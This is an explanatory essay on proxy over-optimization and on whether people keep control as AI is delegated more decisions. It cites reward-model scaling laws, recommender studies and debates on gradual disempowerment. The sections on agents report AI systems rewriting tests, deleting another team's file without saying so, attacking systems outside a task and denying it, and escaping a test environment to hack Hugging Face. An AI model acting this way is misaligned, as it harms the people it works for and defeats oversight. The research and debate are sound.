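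If the world varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test of this kind, however strict. It could match human values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy that includes everything people care about can still fail badly if it trades those things off at the wrong rates, like a restaurant agent that gives up all customer satisfaction to serve more meals. But they prove only that such proxies exist. They describe the spike as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating how often training would produce a bad proxy would require assumptions about which proxies training favors.

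### The unknown danger point

None of these results shows how capable an optimizer must be before optimization becomes dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that performance is bad when the optimizer has full knowledge and maximizes exactly, and that some improvement is possible near the opposite extreme. Cross and colleagues also prove their results for the limit in which optimizing power grows without bound. Neither model relates λ to the size of a language model, the amount of training or the number of hours an agent works alone.

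*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, suggests that as optimization gets stronger, regressional failures tend to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, experience with mild early failures could be a poor guide to the later ones. Adversarial failures are especially hard to see in weak systems, because an adversary may wait until testing is over or may arise only once the system is powerful enough. This ordering is rough and has no numbers attached, and the capability needed to reach each stage could vary widely between tasks.

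So the theory supports the second premise only conditionally. In some plausible environments, enough optimization of a fixed proxy would be catastrophic, but the optimizer required could be slightly more capable than current systems or more capable than any that people will ever build. Narrowing that range requires measurements of real models.

### Deliberately limited optimization

If too much optimization is the danger, designers could build agents that optimize less. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it. Her example of the problem is an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts with a trusted collection of actions, such as records of what human traders have done. It ranks them by the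 proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted collection, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was there. In the grid example, a quantilizer that chose from the top 10 percent of plans would have an average true value of almost 0.6 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout. That is better than any row of the table, because raising λ keeps favoring the one plan with an extraordinary score, while the quantilizer treats it like every other plan in the top 10 percent. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

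The same overview discusses where trusted distributions would come from. Human behavior is a natural source for tasks that people already do, but it contains few examples of designing a new kind of power grid. Small risks also accumulate. An agent that took an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of a blackout 100,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one. Ordinary actions can combine into an extraordinary result. If an agent raised a safety threshold by 1 percent 100 times, the threshold would end up 2.7 times as high, even if each change was one an engineer might have made.

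How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a commenter on Forethought's newsletter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects less intense optimization to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, not only where planning is dangerous. The paper therefore doesn't expect the method to be worth the lost performance. If so, competition would push companies to choose a smaller q or drop the safeguard.

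Other researchers want to abandon the proxy score. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that quantilizers still depend on a utility function and explores agents that don't use one. For now, limited optimization seems most useful for routine work, where there is plenty of safe human behavior to copy. It helps least with the problems people most want powerful AI to solve, because those require actions no one has tried.

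## Whether deployed AI optimizes hard enough

Researchers can't directly measure λ, the optimization pressure in Marklund and colleagues' theorems, in a real language model. Instead, they measure how far the model has moved from its original version, using KL divergence, which developers also penalize during training. The usual unit is the nat. For example, a chatbot that used to give a particular answer one time in 1,000 and now always gives it has moved 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

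### Measuring the pressure on a model

The simplest way to put pressure on a model is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all the answers the model could give by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as in a single try. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among the winning answers. The factor n contributes log n. The logarithm of u averages −1/n among winners, so u^(n−1) contributes −(n − 1)/n. The divergence is 0.19 nats for the better of two answers, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and about 12.8 for the best of a million.

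Divergence limits how likely a rare outcome can become. In the power-grid example, one plan in a million led to a blackout. An agent would have to diverge by at least 6.2 nats to give such a plan a 50% chance of being chosen. Best-of-n would need about 690,000 tries and 12.4 nats to do the same. Both divergences are close to what researchers have already applied to language models, so we can't assume a one-in-a-million plan will stay rare if the proxy happens to favor it.

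But the same divergence in nats can have very different effects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve a model and to over-optimize it. Training can increase divergence without raising the score, for example by teaching a chatbot to prefer British spelling when the score ignores spelling. A tiny change can also matter a lot if it steers the model toward an overrated answer, like the one in 10,000 in Kwa and colleagues' work.

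Length complicates the comparison further, because divergence adds up over a task. Suppose training shifts the model's choice of each word by an average of 0.001 nats. The total divergence is then 1 nat for a 1,000-word answer and 100 nats for an agent that writes 100,000 words of code and notes. On long tasks, a model can therefore depart much further from what it would have done before training, even if each step looks almost the same.

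### Where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a model can move before over-optimization sets in. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. Its judgments on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxy reward models. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded what happened to the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold score, two curves fit the results:

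Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how quickly true reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero shows that true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. True reward falls back to its starting level when the divergence, measured in nats, reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

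The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000 answers. This test makes the formula better evidence than a curve fitted only to data the researchers had already seen.

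The researchers also found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Making the language model five times larger barely changed where the peak came, although they compared only two sizes. They calculated that replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one k times during optimization would put the peak at k times the original d, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. But they warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

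These experiments are now four years old and used GPT-3 series models, but later work suggests that the pattern isn't limited to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model, using GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true reward.

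The newest measurements ask how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. A model that has moved K nats can then gain at most:

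σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Both optimization effort and information limit the gain in average quality. At a divergence of 5.9 nats, even perfect information can't raise average quality by more than 3.4 standard deviations. This suggests letting the divergence grow only about as fast as log(pM), since slower growth wastes data and faster growth risks over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used it to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best gold score followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. Plain log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy data, so the exact shape isn't settled. Either way, extra data raises the score surprisingly little. Under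 the square-root rule, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

So an ordinary optimizer can over-optimize a proxy. In some of these experiments, picking the best of a few hundred or a few thousand answers was enough to reach or pass the peak in true reward. Deployed models can pass it too, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. However, a fall in true reward in these experiments means only a worse answer. The bell curves in Aouad and colleagues' model also contain no rare disasters, so its results can't show whether over-optimization would cause them.

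### Engagement and persuasion

Recommender systems have optimized measurable proxies at commercial scale for longer than chatbots have. One that picks the best of 1,000 candidate posts applies 5.9 nats of optimization each time it fills a slot in a feed. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested what this did on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They collected the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for hundreds of users and the posts those users would have seen in date order, then asked the users about both.

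The algorithm, which optimized for engagement, showed more posts that expressed anger and hostility toward the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users tended to prefer its selection overall but not the political posts it chose, so engagement was a poor proxy for what they wanted from political posts. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

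In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the sites, but their political polarization didn't measurably change. Three months is short, and the users' friends and newspapers were still exposed to ranked feeds. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that changes what people see will change what they believe by a similar amount.

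Language models can write the posts as well as rank them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to stay truthful.

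For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 customers, voters or readers, who each picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the more popular message. The table shows results from a second version, in which they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the trained model did no better than the original. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading, and El and Zou checked its judgments against human judgments.

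| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Training did make the model more persuasive, at least in sales, where people chose its pitch over the original Llama model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent).

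This took very little selection. Choosing the better of two messages moves a model only 0.19 nats from its starting distribution, although the training that followed may have moved the models further. As with the recommender's teasers, no model needed to plan to deceive anyone, because an invented detail that the audience couldn't check could help a pitch win.

The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. The 189 percent rise in misleading social media posts from Qwen was an increase of about three posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while hardly selling any better, which suggests that some of the change came from the training itself and not from what the customers rewarded. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen messages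 would help separate the two explanations.

### Agents that cheat

A model writing a sales pitch can only affect the people who read it, but an agent with access to a computer can also tamper with how its work is measured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of exploiting a proxy into four levels. A model can pad its answers with features that raters like, such as length; fake the reasoning behind an answer; exploit the particular weaknesses of its judge; or change the environment, for example by rewriting the tests that its code has to pass. The reward-model experiments mostly concern the first level, but agents now do all four.

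The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured how often the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

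Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Free space was the proxy, and the agent increased it by deleting a file that whoever wrote the instructions probably assumed it would leave alone. Deceptive intent isn't needed to explain this behavior, although the behavior doesn't rule it out.

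Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested the hacking skills of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find a hidden string of characters, and some looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task, or searched the testing software for the answer. The models attempted to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of runs, with about 475 runs per model, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. When asked whether they had broken the rules, the models didn't always admit it. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

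These rates don't measure optimization pressure. A model trained very hard on well-designed tasks may cheat less than one trained lightly on tasks with obvious loopholes. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent among models sold for similar work suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal. AISI also thinks that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. So greater capability doesn't inevitably bring more cheating, at least of the kind these tests can detect. An agent that cheated too subtly for Gray Swan's scoring to detect would count as honest.

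### Training, markets and reach

Arguments about whether AI optimizes "hard enough" often conflate training pressure, market pressure and reach. Training pressure acts on a single model. Market pressure acts on a whole population of models and business practices, because firms copy whatever is profitable. Reach is how much of the world a system can change, regardless of how hard it has been optimized. For example, a chess program trained under enormous pressure has almost no reach, while the software that controls a dam has a lot of reach even if nobody has optimized it.

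Deployed AI gets enough training pressure to cause over-optimization. The reward-model curves turn downward at levels of optimization that any developer can apply, and agents from several companies exploit the tests they face. But this training rewards narrow outcomes, such as a good answer, a finished task or a few more minutes of viewing. None of this evidence comes from training a system on an outcome as broad as a country's crime rate over ten years, which is closer to what Christiano's policing example would need.

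Market pressure can be broad even when the pressure on each model is weak. Suppose 1,000 online shops each try a different AI sales strategy, and after a month they all copy the most profitable one. Their customers now face the best of 1,000 strategies. This selection again amounts to 5.9 nats, even though no developer has trained anything. If the shops try new variations next month, the pressure increases. Real markets select more slowly and less reliably, because profits depend partly on luck, shops can't always see what a rival is doing, and a strategy that works for one shop may fail for another.

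Whether this pressure discourages or rewards such failures probably depends on whom they harm. A company that buys a coding agent suffers when the agent deletes its files, so it has a reason to choose one that doesn't. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least some leading developers sell capable agents that rarely cheat. But a shop that buys an AI copywriter gains from the false claim about silicone, while its customers are harmed. El and Zou make a similar point about companies and the public in general. Markets therefore seem most likely to reward misleading AI when the people misled are not the buyers and can't easily tell that they have been misled.

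This still rests mostly on argument rather than direct evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* simulates one round of competition, and the recommender experiments each cover a single site. Nobody has followed real firms for several years to see whether the ones with more misleading AI grow faster. Market pressure is the less well measured of the two kinds of pressure, although the society-wide scenarios depend on it more.

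Deployed AI systems differ even more in their reach than in how hard they optimize. A large recommender affects a huge number of people, but it can only choose what to show them next. A coding agent usually serves one person or team, but it can delete, send or publish anything its permissions allow. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a case where agents' reach exceeded what their developers intended. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, to look for answers that would improve their score on a cybersecurity test.

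Wide use can also increase optimization pressure. Maier and colleagues point out that a widely used system changes the world that supplies its training data. If a recommender makes people angrier, angry posts get more clicks, and the next version learns that people want angry posts. A system with few users could make the same mistake without shifting public taste enough for new data to seem to confirm it.

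### From local harm to civilization-wide harm

Most reported harm from AI agents is small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public posts reporting misbehaving agents and sorts them with a language model. About 41 percent of the reports involved no real damage, and 38 percent involved a loss that the user could recover from. In another 17 percent, recovery had a real cost. Irreversible or critical harm appears in 121 reports, or 3.4 percent. The reports are unverified and leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. Only 6 percent are labeled "reward hacking". The most common complaint is that an agent did more than the user wanted.

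Many such incidents don't add up to a civilization-wide disaster. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and cheated on 0.8 percent of them, there would be 8,000 incidents a day. At 62.8 percent, there would be 628,000. Incidents at either rate could waste a lot of money, but most victims would lose an afternoon's work, and the people around them would be unaffected.

Harm on a much larger scale would require many failures at the same time. Suppose 10,000 towns use AI agents to run their water treatment, and each agent has a 1 percent chance in a given year of cutting chemicals to a dangerous level because the readings still look good. If the failures are independent, about 100 towns have bad water that year, and the other 9,900 can send help. But suppose the agents are all copies of one model and share a flaw that appears only in a severe drought. If such a drought has a 1 percent chance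 each year and affects every town, the average is still 100 towns a year, but all 10,000 fail together about once a century and none fail in other years.

This kind of correlation is more likely among copies of the same model than among human operators, who make different mistakes. Competition can also cause it among different models if they all face the same incentive. For instance, every shop's AI might learn to exaggerate because exaggeration sells everywhere. Gray Swan's results are slight evidence against the worry about copies, since models from different developers differ so much in how often they cheat. That evidence would be weaker if most users ended up with the same few models.

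For a flawed proxy to threaten a civilization, AI systems would also need authority over water, power, food, money or weapons, or over the information that people use to govern themselves. Whether they get it depends partly on their capability, because people won't hand a power grid to an agent that can't run one. It also depends on what people choose to permit, which isn't determined by how strongly a model is optimized.

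Finally, the harm would have to spread or build up faster than people could repair it. In the water example, the towns could switch the agents off, boil their water and bring back the old operators if they were still available. A single terrible year would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. The evidence comes from experiments that last hours or months and from incidents that users could see, so it can't show what happens when the pressure continues for decades on systems that nobody can easily switch off.

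## Whether people would keep control of AI that does as it is asked

The third premise is that people will hand over a great many decisions to AI. They could do that and still keep control. A landlord who hires a managing agent may never again choose a tenant or a plumber, but can still fire the agent or sell the building. Delegation would disempower people only if they also lost the equivalent of both these powers to AI that mostly does what they ask.

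### How people delegate now

People can still take back most of what they delegate to AI. Video sites let recommenders fill their feeds without anyone approving each choice, and programmers let agents edit and run code while they do something else. But the sites' engineers can change the recommender, and a programmer can cancel an agent's permissions in seconds.

Anthropic's 2026 study *Who's in Charge?* looked for a more personal kind of delegation in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with its AI model Claude. Automated classifiers found a severe risk of distorting users' picture of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of leaving them with value judgments that weren't really their own in about 1 in 2,100, and of leading them to act against their own values in about 1 in 6,000. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships or how to live. Some users appeared to send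 Claude's drafts of intimate messages word for word.

These rates are low, and they measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. For example, someone who sends an apology drafted by a chatbot may mean every word of it. But if a chatbot had 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would still be about 7,700 a day. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. Ratings are a common proxy for good advice, so a developer who trains on them could produce a chatbot that people like but that leaves them with less control over their lives.

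### Owners and their advisers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that once institutions no longer need human work, they will gradually stop serving people's interests. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people would still own machines and land, and could have AI invest the income for them. He adds, much as Christiano did about the Production Web, that owners can let AI compete without restraint and still collect the profit.

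Davidson also considers AI systems that earn their own wages. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3. Because running copies is profitable, their number would grow until competition pushed the wage down to barely above $1, leaving the AI almost nothing to save. Governments could tax any remaining surplus. A critic replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition also pushes their prices toward their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and stay ahead, and AI systems might do the same.

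Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, called the objection obvious and said the paper hadn't directly addressed it. Greenblatt supposes that developers have learned to build AI that reliably serves whoever it works for. He argues that before a company's directors adopt a new structure, they can ask such an AI what would happen to them under it. If they would lose all their power, they will choose a different structure. They will do this out of self-interest, without needing an agreement with rival companies. They can even let AI make every business decision and still keep control, as long as people ultimately choose how to spend the profits.

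The case that people would keep control relies on what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unsupervised AI could do to gain resources, an AI working for a person could do on that person's behalf. If pension savers own 20 percent of the economy, save as much as other owners do, and have an AI that invests as well as anyone else's, they should still own roughly 20 percent after the transition.

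If everyone is supposed to lose power, the hardest part to explain is how the people at the top would lose theirs. Davidson points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They could ask a truthful AI whether their policies were about to ruin them, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take charge of whatever the delegates had won. Davidson's rough guess, after a couple of days' work on the question, is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

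None of this protects people who own very little. Greenblatt granted that everyone might soon be out of work, and didn't think a typical person should find the argument reassuring. He argued only that some people would still be in control and could support everyone else cheaply. Davidson likewise found the paper's mechanisms much more convincing as a way for most people to lose power to a small elite, even if the elite never plans a coup.

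Another reader of the paper named three conditions that would prevent complete disempowerment. The first is that developers can stop AI from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements, if they want to. The second is that society doesn't give AI strong property rights before it is confident of AI's values. The third is that nobody thinks a war that could destroy humanity is worthwhile. The reader expected all three to hold, but thought feedback between institutions would make any of them hard to restore once lost. The first condition is the most exposed to proxy failure, because an AI that learned from people's approval could slant its reports even if nobody wanted it to.

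### Whom an obedient AI obeys

Jan Kulveit replied that the objection leaves out whom the AI is aligned to. If an AI that runs a government's departments serves the state as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes because they have no practical alternative. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Kulveit expects institutions to get AI that serves them. On this view, a chief executive already partly serves the company, and gets money and status in return for pursuing what it needs.

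Kulveit's example of where this could lead is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. In the 13th century, the king had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say in either. Similarly, AI could earn income in people's names while they had little say over how the money was used.

Another commenter pointed out that kings did not give up power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power with less resistance because they had seen what happened to those who fought. A close parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is an ordinary AI takeover. Duvenaud has offered the English aristocracy as a better parallel for a gradual loss of control. Aristocrats owned the land and had the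 political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Other people overtook them, however, and it is disputed whether AI-run organizations could become that kind of rival to their own shareholders.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see their disempowerment coming and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people. These are fair objections, but they assume that somebody can set the goals as a whole. Duvenaud imagines a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want its written principles to favor world peace, and others want them to put domestic interests first. Factions keep editing the document, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone outside it becomes permanently marginal.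 Each faction gets some of what it asked for, but the combined principles are a proxy for the public interest that nobody chose.

Ownership has a similar weakness because it depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson correctly answered that this is already true, but losing property would do more harm if everyone lived on investments. A worker whose savings disappear can keep earning, whereas someone who lives on a pension and loses it may go hungry. Davidson suggested that governments could tax AI companies, give everyone a share of the money, and require people to invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have their own incomes and wouldn't depend on the government deciding each year to redistribute money, though they would still need the state to enforce their property rights.

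The problem of access to the right investments came up in the same discussion. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in several of the leading AI companies, however good their financial advice. A reader replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. That seems right, and it suggests the outcome Davidson expects, in which the people allowed to invest early end up owning most of the economy.

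### Advice that people don't want

Both objections depend on leaders getting good advice and acting on it. Steve Byrnes, an AI researcher, proposed a half-serious "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", the idea that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists, and they would have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela. He didn't ask, didn't listen, or wanted something else, and it isn't clear why an AI economist would have changed that.

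Institutions can also fail to ask whether a policy is a good idea, even when no individual is foolish. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials prevented some laboratories from testing for the virus. Any sensible adviser would have opposed this if asked directly. Byrnes attributes such failures to junior officials asking what the standard procedure is and senior officials asking which decision is least likely to embarrass them. An obedient AI would answer those questions very well, but its answers would not change the policy.

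People's preferences may shift. Davidson argues that even if AI produces most culture, people with money will decide what succeeds. He expects people who fall for addictive or harmful content to visibly do badly, and those who choose better to gain status and be copied. Kulveit thinks this treats preferences as fixed when culture largely creates them. His example is political discussion on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence the American right, and through it Elon Musk's thinking. Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that if these ideas had ruined Musk's ability to function, he would have lost influence and fewer people would have copied him. But this kind of selection only removes beliefs that hurt a person's success, so it does little against a belief that helps its holder get rich now but leads everyone to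 lose control later.

Davidson used that gap to build the best case he could for the other side, a scenario in which no AI seeks power over people. About 20 leading AI companies operate in several competing regions, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models into products. Customers like AI that flatters them, and frank warnings about the future make the companies look bad, so the companies gradually stop selling AI that gives such warnings. People who profit from handing over control come to believe that doing so is admirable, or that nobody should worry about what happens 20 years from now. Some people still want the truth, but others take their warnings as an insult. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that delivers a little value to its owner and diverts more than 99 percent of what it controls to things no person cares about.

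Davidson found the story more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to things they can't. A company's own staff have good reasons to want honest answers even if its customers don't. Radical cultural change also often comes as older generations die, which may happen much less in a world with advanced medicine. Anthropic's finding about user ratings slightly supports the story, since it suggests that what pleases users can differ from what keeps them in charge. But ratings of private conversations don't come close to showing that an entire market would abandon honest advice about whether humans will stay in control.

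This case also shows that the objection is strong against the claim that AI that faithfully serves people would still leave all of them powerless. It is weaker against the scenario in which AI pursues approval or profit as a stand-in for its owner's interests, without seeking power. Davidson calls this second scenario distinct and worth some consideration, and compares it to the slow loss of control in Christiano's Part I.

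### Two teams

Leaders might also give up control knowingly. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases with the leader's domain afterward. Once some leaders take that bargain, the rest have to match them to stay competitive, even if they care about the longer term. Davidson thought this still required misaligned AI, because a leader with a faithful AI could hand control to it instead. The co-author disagreed, saying that sometimes only bad trade-offs are available.

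A defender of the paper turned this idea into a simple model. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI, with people in charge at the start. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask their AI to do the same for B, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicts that A will survive, with people no longer in power. Both AIs would have done what they were asked, and people would have lost control because A's request didn't require keeping them in charge and the contest rewarded only power.

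Greenblatt questioned whether the condition would slow B down, and whether only one team could survive. He gave B a random lead over A, equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, to make the contest less artificial. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, while letting people decide how that power is eventually used and setting aside a tiny fraction of its resources to keep them alive. In that case, B wins almost half the time.

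If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that one extra month of safety work would give B a 50 percent chance of success, either by solving the problem or by producing AI that helps to finish the job. B now wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six possible months:

P(B wins and its people stay in charge) = (2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6

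That is a third of the original 1/2. A two-month delay with the same chance of success would reduce it to 1/12, and a three-month delay would leave B with no chance. The result depends heavily on A's indifference. If A also paused for a month and had the same chance of success, neither team would fall behind the other, and people would remain in charge of the winner half the time. An agreement to wait would therefore triple the chance of a good outcome. Greenblatt noted that if A's people cared about keeping control, the two teams could in principle make such an agreement.

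These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how long the safety work would take. Greenblatt also didn't regard a loss by B as gradual disempowerment. He thought the problem would be that B failed to align its AI and A never tried.

### Paying once or paying forever

Greenblatt said the underlying disagreement was whether keeping human control uses up resources once or continually. Suppose now that both teams can survive and start with equal resources. In one case, B spends half its resources on making its AI trustworthy and then grows as fast as A. In the other, B gives up nothing at first, but constant checking makes it fall 5 percent further behind A every year. The table uses these invented figures to show B's share of their combined resources.

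| Years later | B pays half its resources once | B falls 5 percent further behind each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 37% |
| 50 | 33% | 7% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.6% |

If people pay a very large cost once, they keep a third of everything, but a recurring cost that looks trivial in any single year eventually leaves them with almost nothing. Whether the cost recurs therefore matters much more than the size of today's safety budgets, which is weak evidence about who is right.

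The defender of the two-team model argued that competition could lead people to lose control even if AI starts out aligned. Owners can't be sure that an AI is aligned without expensive checks, and it would be reckless to trust it without them, but companies that skip the checks will get ahead. An obedient AI might also offer to build a successor that will win the market but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and its owner might accept. If every generation carried the same independent risk, the chance that the AI was still aligned would fall below half after seven generations and below 10 percent after 22.

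Greenblatt expects the opposite, because the first trustworthy AI would help align the next one, and each step should get easier. He accepts that the early AI might fail at this, but he treats that risk as a one-time reduction in the odds of success. The issue is partly empirical. His view gains support if developers find that checking each new model takes a shrinking share of their effort, while a constant or growing share would favor the pessimists.

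Coordination could make even a continuing burden bearable, since B wouldn't fall behind if A accepted it too. Duvenaud says that fully aligned personal AI wouldn't necessarily solve this kind of collective problem, but he isn't certain. He thinks it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a treaty that no human had thought of. But they might also race to make binding threats first, or the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually ruin them. Even willing negotiators have to agree on how to divide the gains, and often no division is obviously fair.

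Verification may be another obstacle. Davidson, arguing the pessimists' side, notes that one country's AI can't confirm that another's will keep a promise unless it inspects how the other was trained. The second country may refuse, because the inspecting AI is itself unverified and could leak the country's secrets. On the other side, Davidson points out that only a few states and companies would need to agree, and that they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

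Ordinary people would find it harder to keep control than companies or states would. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that millions of AI systems, each loyal to a different person with different goals, would coordinate less well than the AI of a company or a state. Individuals could then lose influence as a group even as each person's tools improved. As a remedy, the post proposes a state that aims to empower its citizens, which better personal assistants can't replace.

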